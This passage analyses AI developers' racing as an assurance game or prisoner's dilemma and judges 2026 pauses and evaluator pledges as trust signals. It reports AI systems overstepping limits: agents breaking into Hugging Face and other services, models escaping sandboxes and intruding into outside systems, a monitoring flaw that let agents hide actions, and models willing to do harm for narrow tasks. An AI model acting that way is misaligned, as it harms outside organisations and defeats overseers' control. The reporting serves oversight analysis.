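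Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give listeners two tests for a promise. The first is whether the speaker would want to keep the promise if the listener believed it. In the assurance game the promise passes, because the speaker would get 4 by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. The second is whether a speaker that planned to break the promise would still want the listener to believe it. In the assurance game it would, which is Aumann's point, so the promise fails this test. In the prisoner's dilemma, where T is 5, the promise fails both tests, because a speaker that was believed would get 5 by breaking its word and 4 by keeping it.

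Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but suspect that talk would still "do a good deal" to get both hunters to go after the stag. They think people start from the usual meaning of a speaker's words and then ask why he would want them to believe it. A hunter who wants the stag has an obvious reason to say so, because he can't catch it alone, and if he expects his partner to believe him, he has no reason to go after a hare. Talk then works because both expect it to, though it would be just as consistent for both to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin point out that antitrust law disapproves of competitors discussing prices, although a firm that planned to cheat would be just as keen to suggest that everyone charge more.

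### Doves, hawks and committed racers

Players in Baliga and Sjöström's model, unlike Aumann's hunters, don't know each other's payoffs. Talk can keep a few committed racers from frightening everyone into racing, but it fails if the players most eager to race are supposed to admit it while all the others promise restraint. Rivals would arm against anyone who admitted it, so the eager players would do better to promise restraint as well. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everybody still races under this scheme.

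In the scheme that works, both players announce "Dove" or "Hawk" at the same time before choosing. The players most eager to race, including all the committed racers, say Dove. So do the least eager, who are the great majority if committed racers are rare. Those in between say Hawk.

| Announcements | What the players then do |
|---|---|
| Both say Dove | The least eager restrain, the most eager race |
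| Both say Hawk | Both restrain |
| One says Dove, the other Hawk | Both race |

A committed racer says Dove because that makes its rival most likely to hold back. The players least eager to race also say Dove, because they too want their rival to hold back, and saying Hawk would only get them into more races. A player in the middle says Hawk because it cares most about matching its rival's choice, and saying Hawk lets it know exactly what to expect. Two players who both say Hawk can trust each other because a committed racer would have said Dove.

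When both players say Dove, each knows that the other is not from the middle group. Fear of the committed racers would otherwise spread through that group to players with little wish to race. Those players still run some risk of meeting an eager racer, but the risk is too small to make them race.

In the earlier example, 1 percent of possible rivals were committed racers and every developer raced. With the same numbers, Baliga and Sjöström's equations put 14 percent of rivals in the most eager group, 6 percent in the middle and 80 percent in the least eager. Both developers show restraint in 65 percent of meetings, only one does in 22 percent, and both race in 13 percent. A developer whose cost of racing is 4 loses 1.6 on average, compared with 4 when nobody talks. If only one rival in 10,000 were a committed racer, both developers would show restraint about 95 percent of the time.

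Success isn't guaranteed. The model also has equilibria in which players ignore each other's messages, and another in which both restrain only about half the time, however rare committed racers are. The scheme also depends on some players choosing to sound hostile. If every developer calls for restraint, listeners can't tell which of them are committed racers, and Aumann's problem returns.

### Promises in the laboratory

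*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) tested whether messages sent before a stag hunt increase cooperation. The safe choice paid 800 whatever the partner did, cooperating together paid 1,000 each, and cooperating alone paid nothing. In the last 11 of 22 rounds, no pairs cooperated without messages, 53 percent cooperated when one player could announce a plan, and 90 percent cooperated when both could. But these payoffs don't test Aumann's objection, because a player who intended to play safe gained nothing by misleading the other.

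In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) changed the payoffs so that a player could gain by misleading the other. Playing safe brought 900 if the partner cooperated and 700 if not. Both players could send messages, and 81 percent of the messages promised cooperation. Only 42 percent of the choices were cooperative, compared with 19 percent without messages. When both players had promised to cooperate, they did so only half the time, against 96 percent when the researchers repeated the game from Cooper and colleagues. Clark, Kay and Sefton concluded that Aumann was right that such agreements are fragile.

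Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He tested Aumann's claim that an agreement to cooperate "conveys no information about what the players will do". His 252 participants in Barcelona played ten rounds with changing partners, and in most sessions one player in each pair first wrote down what he or she intended to do. Each player earned 90 if both cooperated. A player who played safe earned 80 if the partner cooperated and 70 otherwise, so a player who planned to play safe gained 10 if the partner believed a false promise. A player who cooperated alone earned 50, 10 or 0, depending on the version of the game, which put the trust threshold between two thirds and seven eighths. Charness pooled the three versions because their results were so similar.

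| Charness's treatment | Senders who promised cooperation | Promises that were true | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, no messages | – | – | 16% |
| Stag hunt, message before choice | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| Stag hunt, choice before message | 82% | 57% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message before choice | 79% | 10% | 2% |

The third row reports a test of Farrell's 1988 remark that Aumann's objection is compelling if a player chooses a move before choosing a message, but much less clear if the message comes first. When senders had to choose their move before writing their message, some groups of six cooperated almost all the time and others hardly ever did. This matters for developers because they settle their budgets and chip orders long before most of their public statements. A promise is easier to believe if the developer makes it while its plans are still open.

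Charness also tried the payoffs that Clark and colleagues had used, with one sender instead of two, and 84 percent of pairs cooperated. The payoffs alone therefore can't explain why the two experiments had different results. Without claiming to have settled the question, he suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret, that people may trust handwriting more than a computer message, or that the participants may have expected different things of each other.

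Charness's prisoner's dilemma shows that a promise to cooperate is weak evidence of which game the speaker is playing. His senders promised cooperation 95 percent of the time in the stag hunts and 79 percent in the dilemma. A listener who thought the two games equally likely should raise the probability of a stag hunt only from 50 to 55 percent on hearing a promise. If speakers kept their word as often as his senders did, the promise would have a 56 percent chance of being kept. In the running assurance game, a developer holds back only if the chance that the other will cooperate is at least 67 percent, so it would still race.

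### Promises in larger groups

Talk can help groups as well as pairs. In *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, Blume and Ortmann (2007) had groups of nine play eight rounds of the minimum-effort game. Each round paid $1.30 per person if everybody chose an effort of 7 and $0.70 if everybody chose 1, but anyone who chose 7 while another member chose 1 got only $0.10. In some groups, all nine members announced a number before each round and saw how many members had announced each number.

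At the end, a majority chose 7 in six of the eight groups with messages and in none of the four groups without them. Average earnings over the eight rounds were about $7.60 with messages and $4.40 without. Messages did not raise first-round choices, as about 80 percent of participants chose 7 with or without them. After that, most groups with messages kept their effort high. In three of the four groups without messages, one person chose 1 in the first round and the others quickly lowered their effort.

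One of the groups with messages still fell to 1, and another settled around 4 and 5. In those two groups, many people announced 7 and then chose less. Only one of the eight groups earned the maximum of $10.40, and one earned $3.90 per person, less than any group that couldn't talk. Blume and Ortmann also tried a game in which earnings depended on the group's middle choice, so a single low choice did no harm. A majority ended up choosing 7 in seven of the eight groups with messages, compared with two of the eight without. How far developers could rely on talk may therefore depend on whether restraint would survive if one of them kept racing.

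Players in these experiments only had to use messages to settle what they would do, but developers are also unsure what their rivals want. Blume and Ortmann leave open whether messages would still help a group that had already played a few rounds without them, which is closer to the position of developers that are already racing.

Such developers can judge each other by what they do as well as what they say. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich compared cheap talk with seeing what an opponent had done in the previous round. Both led to more cooperation and better coordination than no information, and which helped more depended on the game.

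### Why expense alone proves little

A developer whose promises nobody believes might try to back them with money. Suppose it is in a mutual race that gives it a payoff of 2, and an expensive gesture would convince its rival to restrain. A trustworthy developer, one with the payoffs of the assurance game, would then restrain too and raise its payoff from 2 to 4, so it would pay up to 2 for the gesture. An exploiter, one with the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, would keep racing against the restrained rival and raise its payoff from 2 to 5, so it would pay up to 3.

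An exploiter would therefore match any sum that a trustworthy developer was willing to spend. Only an exploiter would gain from a gesture that cost 2.5, so a rival that saw one should become more suspicious. A large donation to safety research might do a lot of good, but its size alone wouldn't prove that the donor would match a rival's restraint.

The gesture is informative only if it lowers an exploiter's payoff more than a trustworthy developer's. With these payoffs, the reduction would have to be less than 2 for the trustworthy developer and more than 3 for the exploiter. Restraint itself can work this way, because an exploiter that holds back gives up more than a trustworthy developer does.

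The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust between states on this idea. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. He uses the theory to discuss how Mikhail Gorbachev tried to reassure the West at the end of the Cold War. He later developed the theory in the book *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005).

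### Steps that an exploiter would rather not copy

Two developers could split the running game into two rounds and risk only part of the stakes in the first. Suppose each thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the other is trustworthy. In a single round, a trustworthy developer would race, because it would need that chance to be 67 percent to hold back. With two rounds, the developers would restrain themselves in the second only if both had done so in the first. However, an exploiter could hold back in the first round and then race against a trusting rival in the second.

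The table gives what each type of developer can expect over both rounds, if trustworthy rivals restrain in the first round and exploiters race.

| Share of the stakes in round one | Trustworthy: restrains first / races first | Exploiter: restrains first / races first | Who restrains first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.56 / 2.08 | 2.88 / 2.24 | Both types |
| 45% | 2.26 / 2.18 | 2.48 / 2.54 | Only the trustworthy |
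| 70% | 1.96 / 2.28 | 2.08 / 2.84 | Neither type |

If the first step is too small, an exploiter copies it and waits for the larger prize. If it is too large, even a trustworthy developer won't risk it. When the step is between 43 and 50 percent of the stakes, only a trustworthy developer takes it, and two developers that both take it can safely show restraint in the second round. The exploiter wants its rival's trust more than the trustworthy developer does, but it gives up more to win it. Against a restrained rival, it passes up a share of 5 in the first round, while the trustworthy developer passes up a share of 3.

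So the opening step has to be small enough to risk but more than a token. Developers that trust each other less need a smaller step. At 30 percent trust, it would involve about 35 percent of the stakes, and below 29 percent no way of dividing this game into steps works. The best steps would let a developer that exploits its partner gain a lot while the partner loses little, but they are hard to find when one developer's gain comes mostly at the other's expense.

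International relations scholars disagree about how often such steps exist. According to Yoder and Haynes (2020), "offensive realists" hold that states must assume the worst about each other. Others reply that well-meaning states can always find a signal costly enough to be credible but not too costly to risk, even when they start with little trust. That reply is too hopeful for the game above, in which very low trust rules the signal out. Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in the laboratory, and the published version of their work, *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, reports strong support for the direction of the effects the model predicts.

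Small steps may also help when there are more than two developers. *Overcoming Mistrust* (Kydd, 2000) shows that small cooperative gestures at the start can overcome mistrust in a dilemma with any number of players.

A patient exploiter can defeat this approach, as Britain's 1935 naval agreement with Germany shows. The agreement limited the German fleet to 35 percent of the size of Britain's. Baliga and Sjöström recount that the British found Hitler's real strength hard to assess but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler signed the agreement without intending to respect it, and later abandoned it. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, said that the western powers had "let us slip through the risky zone" until Germany was better armed than they were.

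Germany fits the first row of the table. It gained more from being left alone while it was weak than it could have gained by racing openly at once, so it copied the behaviour of a trustworthy state. A developer that is behind its rivals may be in a similar position. If it expects to be much stronger in two years, it loses little by holding back for the first six months, so its rivals should treat its restraint as weaker evidence of trustworthiness than restraint by a developer that could win by racing now.

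### Giving up the gains from racing alone

A developer can also reassure its rivals by reducing what it would gain by racing while they hold back. Suppose an exploiter gives up something that would be useful only to a lone racer, so that T, its payoff from racing alone, falls from 5 to 3.5 while its other payoffs stay the same. Mutual restraint still gives it 4, which is now more than T, so it has the payoffs of an assurance game.

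A concession like this reassures the rival because neither a trustworthy developer nor an exploiter would now race against a restrained competitor. The rival still can't tell which type it is dealing with, since both would make the concession. A trustworthy developer loses nothing by making it, because it never planned to race alone. An exploiter stuck in a mutual race benefits, because it can then get a payoff of 4 instead of 2. A large penalty for breaking a promise works in the same way.

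The former exploiter still has to trust its rival. With T at 3.5, it would restrain itself only if it thought the rival was at least 80 percent likely to do the same. A larger concession lowers this trust threshold, to 40 percent if T falls to 1, so both developers would have reason to go beyond the minimum concession.

As a concession, a developer could sign a contract that gives its rivals the profits from any model it trains while they are holding back. The contract would lower T. It would leave P unchanged because it would lapse as soon as the rivals raced, so the developer would lose nothing if it was wrong to trust them. But competitors that shared profits this way could face an antitrust suit. The contract would also do little to deter a developer that wanted power more than money, and a developer that gained control of a superintelligence could ignore the courts.

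A developer could hand a neutral custodian some of the chips it needs for a large training run. This would be harder to evade and would limit what the developer could build, whatever its motives. But the developer would also be weaker if its rivals kept racing, so P would fall along with T. Going first would therefore be risky, though rivals could reduce the risk by handing over their own chips at the same time. The reassurance would last only as long as the developer could not quickly buy or rent replacements.

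## The pledges and pauses of 2026 judged as signals

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, OpenAI shelved a model it had planned to release, and both companies agreed to let outside evaluators in. They gave up time, money or privacy by doing so, which made these acts more than talk. But an act reassures a rival only if the rival can see it and a developer planning to race would not have done the same. If the rival is reassured, it should slow down too.

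### OpenAI's pause in August

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded by stopping its most capable models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters until it had safer ways to let them.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed another halt. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from how well it scores on tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI was also worried that Astra, an upcoming model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without human help, and it had already slowed work on that model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model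 citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks.

OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company began releasing Astra on 3 September.

The company described the security work as very costly for its research and estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity being monitored. But a developer can recover such costs even if its rivals keep racing. Suppose another break-in would cost it 50 in lawsuits, lost customers and repairs, and two weeks of security work would cut the chance of one from 10 percent to 2 percent. The work would then save the developer 4 on average. If two weeks of lost time cost 3, it should pause whatever its rivals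 do, even if it is determined to win the race.

If two more weeks would only cut the chance from 2 to 1 percent, they would gain the developer 0.5 and lose it 3. A developer that was only protecting itself would stop after the first two weeks, so its rivals could learn something about its other motives from any longer pause. OpenAI restarted its work piece by piece as each part met the new security requirements, as we would expect from a company protecting itself. It also faced real legal danger. In November, California sued the company, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

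Critics can fairly say that such pauses reveal little about whether a company would hold back for the sake of others. But a developer in an assurance game matches others' restraint out of self-interest, so a selfish pause could still be relevant evidence. OpenAI's pause suggests that it takes the danger from its own models seriously enough to give up some speed, and that concern should lower T, its payoff from racing alone.

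However, OpenAI was guarding against a danger it could reduce by itself. It fixed its own test environments while everyone else kept training, and it set no conditions on what they did. On 6 September, OpenAI wrote that it would slow or stop work on any system it could not sufficiently safeguard. Like Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if safe AI proved impossible, this statement leaves open what the company would do if its rivals had stopped and it had a system it thought it could control.

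### A second pause and a shelved model

On 20 September, one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of AI agents to look for other ways out. The agents found unknown flaws in the software and escaped from some of the restricted environments. After making repairs, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of these models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

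This pause was wider than the first, but it failed as a signal because OpenAI was late to announce that it had ended. The company had made the pause public by 25 September but did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. For 22 days after training resumed, anyone relying on OpenAI's announcements would have thought the pause was still in force, and a rival that slowed down to match it would have done so alone.

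Outsiders with access to OpenAI's systems had trouble confirming its repairs too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the research organisation Redwood Research had tested the company's monitoring earlier in the year and found a flaw in it that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

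OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters at the end of September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Shelving it meant forgoing sales while competitors had new models to offer, so this may have cost OpenAI more than either pause. But a developer set on racing would also hesitate to sell an unreliable agent two months after the Hugging Face break-in became public. OpenAI could still learn from the model internally, and other companies could not see whether it was doing so.

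### Anthropic's suspensions

Anthropic also had accidents, in which its models reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off and then got into the systems of outside organisations. The company said on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had responded by halting cyber evaluations by outside parties and pausing its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It blamed the incidents on poor operational security and on two faults in the models, which reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

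These measures are even weaker evidence about pace than OpenAI's were. External cyber evaluations test a model rather than improve it, so halting them need not slow training. Pausing the riskier training environments probably slowed some work, but Anthropic could keep using the others.

OpenAI and Anthropic paused within weeks of each other, but Anthropic may not have been responding to OpenAI. Anthropic was describing changes it had made over the previous month, so it may well have started before OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August. Both companies were responding to accidents in similar tests, which seems a simpler explanation for why they paused so close together.

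### Releases and investments in the same weeks

Competitors kept releasing models throughout. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay and two days into OpenAI's second pause. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists, under the same date, a risk assessment of the model by METR and Anthropic. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, initially with restricted access, while OpenAI was still not training its best models.

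Like the dates of Google's later Gemini releases, these dates prove little, because most of the work must have come before the pauses. A release is also weak evidence of whether the next training run has begun. Longer-term plans are better evidence of the pace a developer expects. The newsletter that told readers about OpenAI's August pause, *Pacing our model development*, also announced that the company was joining a data centre project of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio. A developer could use such a site to serve customers or do safety research, so the investment doesn't prove that OpenAI intends to race. But it would be a strange time to make that commitment if the company expected a long slowdown.

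The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two halts of reinforcement learning lasted a total of 25 days, about 7 percent of a year, although it kept its largest run paused for longer. In the two-round game of the previous section, an exploiter copied the trustworthy developer when the first round carried only 20 percent of the stakes. Seven percent of a year isn't necessarily 7 percent of the stakes, since a few weeks could matter a great deal near the end of a close race. Still, a developer that meant to race for years could lose 25 days without much harm to its position, particularly if the security work prevented a longer interruption later.

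### The pledge that a rival matched

The evaluator pledges come closest to one developer responding to another. On 12 September, Amodei promised independent evaluators employee-like access, including offices, badges and company laptops. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

Anthropic kept its commitment about a month later. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started work. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that both Anthropic and OpenAI had wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, but Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations.

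OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will examine the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo's stay is the longest of those with a stated length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how its team will check whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

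| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
| Talking to employees | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Approved staff only, unless Apollo involves OpenAI first |
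| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Apollo's team had four months of work ahead and would finish in about March 2027. By December 2026, OpenAI's programme had therefore produced agreements, but Apollo's full results could hardly have been ready.

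Several researchers think OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in until the company dismissed him and two other safety employees. He calls the promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of what the evaluators examine.

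OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, takes a middle view that seems about right. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the evaluators are credible, but he doesn't think it fulfils the pledge.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but some of Anthropic's arrangements with evaluators differ from METR's. The nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* contrasts this with an open letter in which a group of evaluators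 argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

### What letting evaluators in can signal

The terms matter because they determine whether a careless developer would also gain from making the same offer. Suppose that letting outsiders in improves a developer's reputation by 2. A careful developer expects to lose 0.5 from their findings, while a careless one expects to lose 3. Only the careful developer gains from the offer, so a rival can infer that a developer who makes it is careful. If developers can choose what the outsiders examine and whom they meet, the careless developer's expected loss might fall to 1. Both kinds of developer would then let outsiders in, and a rival would learn much less from the offer.

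By this standard, Anthropic's agreement with METR is the better signal. METR can publish damaging conclusions without permission, and employees can tell it about problems it didn't know to look for. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo has some of the same value, because Apollo can say publicly which questions it could not assess.

Even the better agreement mainly distinguishes careful developers from careless ones. It doesn't show which developers would match a rival's restraint. A favourable report could even make a developer more confident in its own methods, and so more willing to race alone.

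Evaluators would help more if they also told rivals how fast a company was developing its models. But Anthropic cites information about computing power and training as examples of what it can't share publicly for commercial reasons. METR's team may see some of this information, but the current agreements may not have evaluators publish everything they could usefully verify.

### The White House accord

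On 29 September, six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI.

The list of signatories gives reason to doubt that signing distinguishes developers that intend to show restraint from those that don't. Meta signed, although Zuckerberg had implied two weeks earlier that the industry had no need to slow down together. Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that race, also signed. A developer that planned to exploit its rivals' restraint could have signed and given up almost nothing, because the accord does not require any signatory to train more slowly. It might have lost more by refusing a president's invitation.

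The accord extended the idea of outside evaluation to companies that had not joined the original exchange between Amodei and Altman, but weakened it, because a company can hire an external auditor without giving anyone the access an employee has. OpenAI now presents its four agreements as support for its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz observes that the company's announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. No comparable programme at Google, Meta or xAI seems to have become public by the end of November.

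### Matching promises and matching pace

Someone who believes developers are in an assurance game could cite this sequence as evidence. Anthropic moved first, and OpenAI promised to match it. Four more companies then accepted a weaker version, and Anthropic and OpenAI each let evaluators in or signed agreements to do so, although no law required it. This looks like conditional cooperation, in which each party does its share because another has done so.

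Altman's decision to match Amodei's commitment does show that a credible example can change what a competitor feels obliged to offer. But Amodei's commitment was unconditional, so Anthropic wasn't waiting for assurance about OpenAI. Altman also had his own reasons to match it, because OpenAI was under scrutiny over Hugging Face and a rival was about to look more responsible. Developers in a prisoner's dilemma would also copy a popular safety measure that barely slowed them down. And when it came to carrying out the pledge, OpenAI gave its evaluators less than Anthropic had given METR a month before.

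If developers were reciprocating in pace, one would postpone a training run, a second would postpone its own in response, and each would be ready to resume if the other did. The pauses of 2026 instead began after accidents at the company that paused, and OpenAI ended its pause once it had made repairs. By 26 October, when Anthropic filed the prospectus that disclosed a delay in its own training, OpenAI had been training again for 25 days.

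This does not mean that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because none of them had much reason to think that the others had stopped. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause only after it was over, and disclosed the end of its September pause three weeks late. Even a rival that wanted mutual restraint above all would have had little time to respond to either pause. Investors gave rivals another reason to wait. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, the Council on Foreign Relations fellow Connor Martin notes that AI stocks fell after the September calls for a slowdown, and argues that markets push companies away from restraint even when their leaders are sincere.

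In the newsletter about its August pause, OpenAI called for changes to California's SB 53 that would require developers to monitor their most capable models for serious incidents during training. This was a step towards asking its competitors to share a burden that affects speed. OpenAI had just accepted that burden, so it had reason to want its rivals to carry it too, whether or not they are in a stag hunt.

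## Whether developers who can check on each other still need enforcement

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, start from this exchange and ask why coordination is hard. Hassabis's answer comes closer to stating R > T than a general call for a slowdown does, because the question assumed that everyone else would stop, but it was also cheap talk.

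In an assurance game, Amodei's difficulty might not matter, because developers would need to check on one another but might not need anyone to enforce the agreement.

### Checking, retaliation and penalties

Verification lets a developer see whether its rivals are holding back. If they aren't, the developer can retaliate by racing too. Enforcement adds either a penalty from a government, court or contract for a developer that races, or a physical limit that stops it from racing.

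Katzke and Futerman argue that verification does not change the game's payoffs. States in an assurance game keep an agreement because each knows that the other would see a breach and respond by racing. If developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, checking and retaliation can do even more, because together they reduce the expected gain from cheating.

In the running dilemma, a developer gets 5 by racing alone, 4 from mutual restraint and 2 from mutual racing. Suppose checks catch a secret racer with probability *d*, early enough for its rival to race too. A caught racer then receives 2 instead of 5, and its rival receives 2 instead of 0. On average, T is 5 − 3*d* and S is 2*d*.

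| Chance of catching a racer in time | T | S | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 | 0.0 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| 40% | 3.8 | 0.8 | Assurance game | 86% |
| 60% | 3.2 | 1.2 | Assurance game | 50% |
| 80% | 2.6 | 1.6 | Assurance game | 22% |

Once the chance of detection passes one third, developers that would otherwise exploit each other are in an assurance game, even without a penalty. Better checks then reduce the trust they need, because a developer that restrains itself alone loses less if it finds out sooner that the other has not.

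False alarms make it risky to rely on retaliation. If checks wrongly accuse a developer in 5 percent of rounds and its rival responds by racing permanently, restraint will probably break down within 14 rounds even if nobody cheats. Developers could wait for confirmation before they retaliate, but that gives a real cheat more time.

### Pacing capability to safety

Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine how far this kind of self-policing can go in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which appeared twelve days after Amodei's first essay on pacing. Their model works as follows:

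1. Two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1. They can change it at any moment, and each sees how capable the other's technology is.
2. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of alignment research and of institutions, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1.
3. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities are at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster can strike at any time and would end both firms' profits for good.
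4. A firm with capability A earns profits at the rate *e*^(αA − βB), where *e* is the base of natural logarithms and B is its rival's capability. Its own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them. It discounts future profits at the rate *r*.

The firms in this model care only about profit, so harm to anyone else gives them no reason to slow down. Restraint means "pacing", or advancing exactly as fast as safety does.

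One of the paper's examples uses α = 2, β = 1, *r* = 3 and *g* = 0.5. The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes, jumps to a constant λ when capability passes the threshold. If the risk instead grows with the distance from safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would give racing the same value. A hazard of 0.9 means a 59 percent chance of disaster in one unit of time, which is how long a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability.

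Two firms that start level at the safety threshold and pace forever each get 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*(α − β)), which is 0.4. If both race forever, each gets 1 ÷ (*r* − (α − β) + λ), which is 0.345 when λ is 0.9. Two cutoffs divide the possible hazards:

- Below (1 − *g*)(α − β), here 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and the firms can't sustain pacing.
- Between 0.5 and 1, pacing and racing are both equilibria.
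- Above (1 − *g*)α, here 1, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not.

To see how these ranges relate to the two games, imagine that each firm had to choose between pacing and racing once, and could never react to the other. Its payoffs would be:

| Hazard | R | T | P | S | Game without reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.556 | 0.435 | 0.303 | Both prefer racing by all |
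| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.345 | 0.256 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.370 | 0.313 | 0.238 | Assurance game |

At a hazard of 0.9, each firm would be tempted to race if its rival kept pacing regardless. Both keep pacing because each can see the other start to race and respond by racing too, which would leave the firm that raced first with 0.345 instead of 0.417. The threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races permanently. So in the middle range, the firms face a prisoner's dilemma, and the threat of retaliation keeps them pacing. Above the upper cutoff, neither firm is tempted to race against a pacing rival, so they don't need the threat.

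Slowing down alone can still be a mistake in the middle range. In the paper's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, one firm is at the safety threshold and its rival is 0.1 units behind. If the leader paces until the rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. If the rival instead paced after catching up, the leader would get about 0.37. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do next, even though each firm can see everything the other has done so far.

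Faster safety research reduces the need for retaliation. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and a hazard of 0.6 moves from the middle range to the range without temptation. But the firms in this model can't speed up safety research themselves, so the model is of little use for deciding how they should divide their budgets.

Firms also have to stop racing early enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms prefer to keep racing once capability is more than about 0.06 units ahead of safety, because they would lose too much growth waiting for safety to catch up and would still be exposed to disaster in the meantime. If both race from the threshold, they reach that point after about 0.12 units of time. After that, they would keep racing even if each could see exactly what the other was doing.

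### Progress that rivals cannot see

Developers use their newest models internally before they release them, so rivals learn of their progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this delay as a fixed lag, L. A model that a firm builds today becomes public, earns profits and creates risk only after L units of time. A firm that breaks an agreement can therefore race for that long before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it builds in secret.

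The table uses the paper's formula with constant hazards to show what a firm gets by racing secretly and then openly. Pacing is worth 0.400 in every case.

| Lag before the rival responds | Hazard 0.6 | Hazard 0.9 | Hazard 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.345 | 0.313 |
| 0.1 | 0.402 | 0.360 | 0.326 |
| 0.3 | 0.427 | 0.382 | 0.345 |
| 1 | 0.465 | 0.410 | 0.366 |
| Rival never responds | 0.476 | 0.417 | 0.370 |

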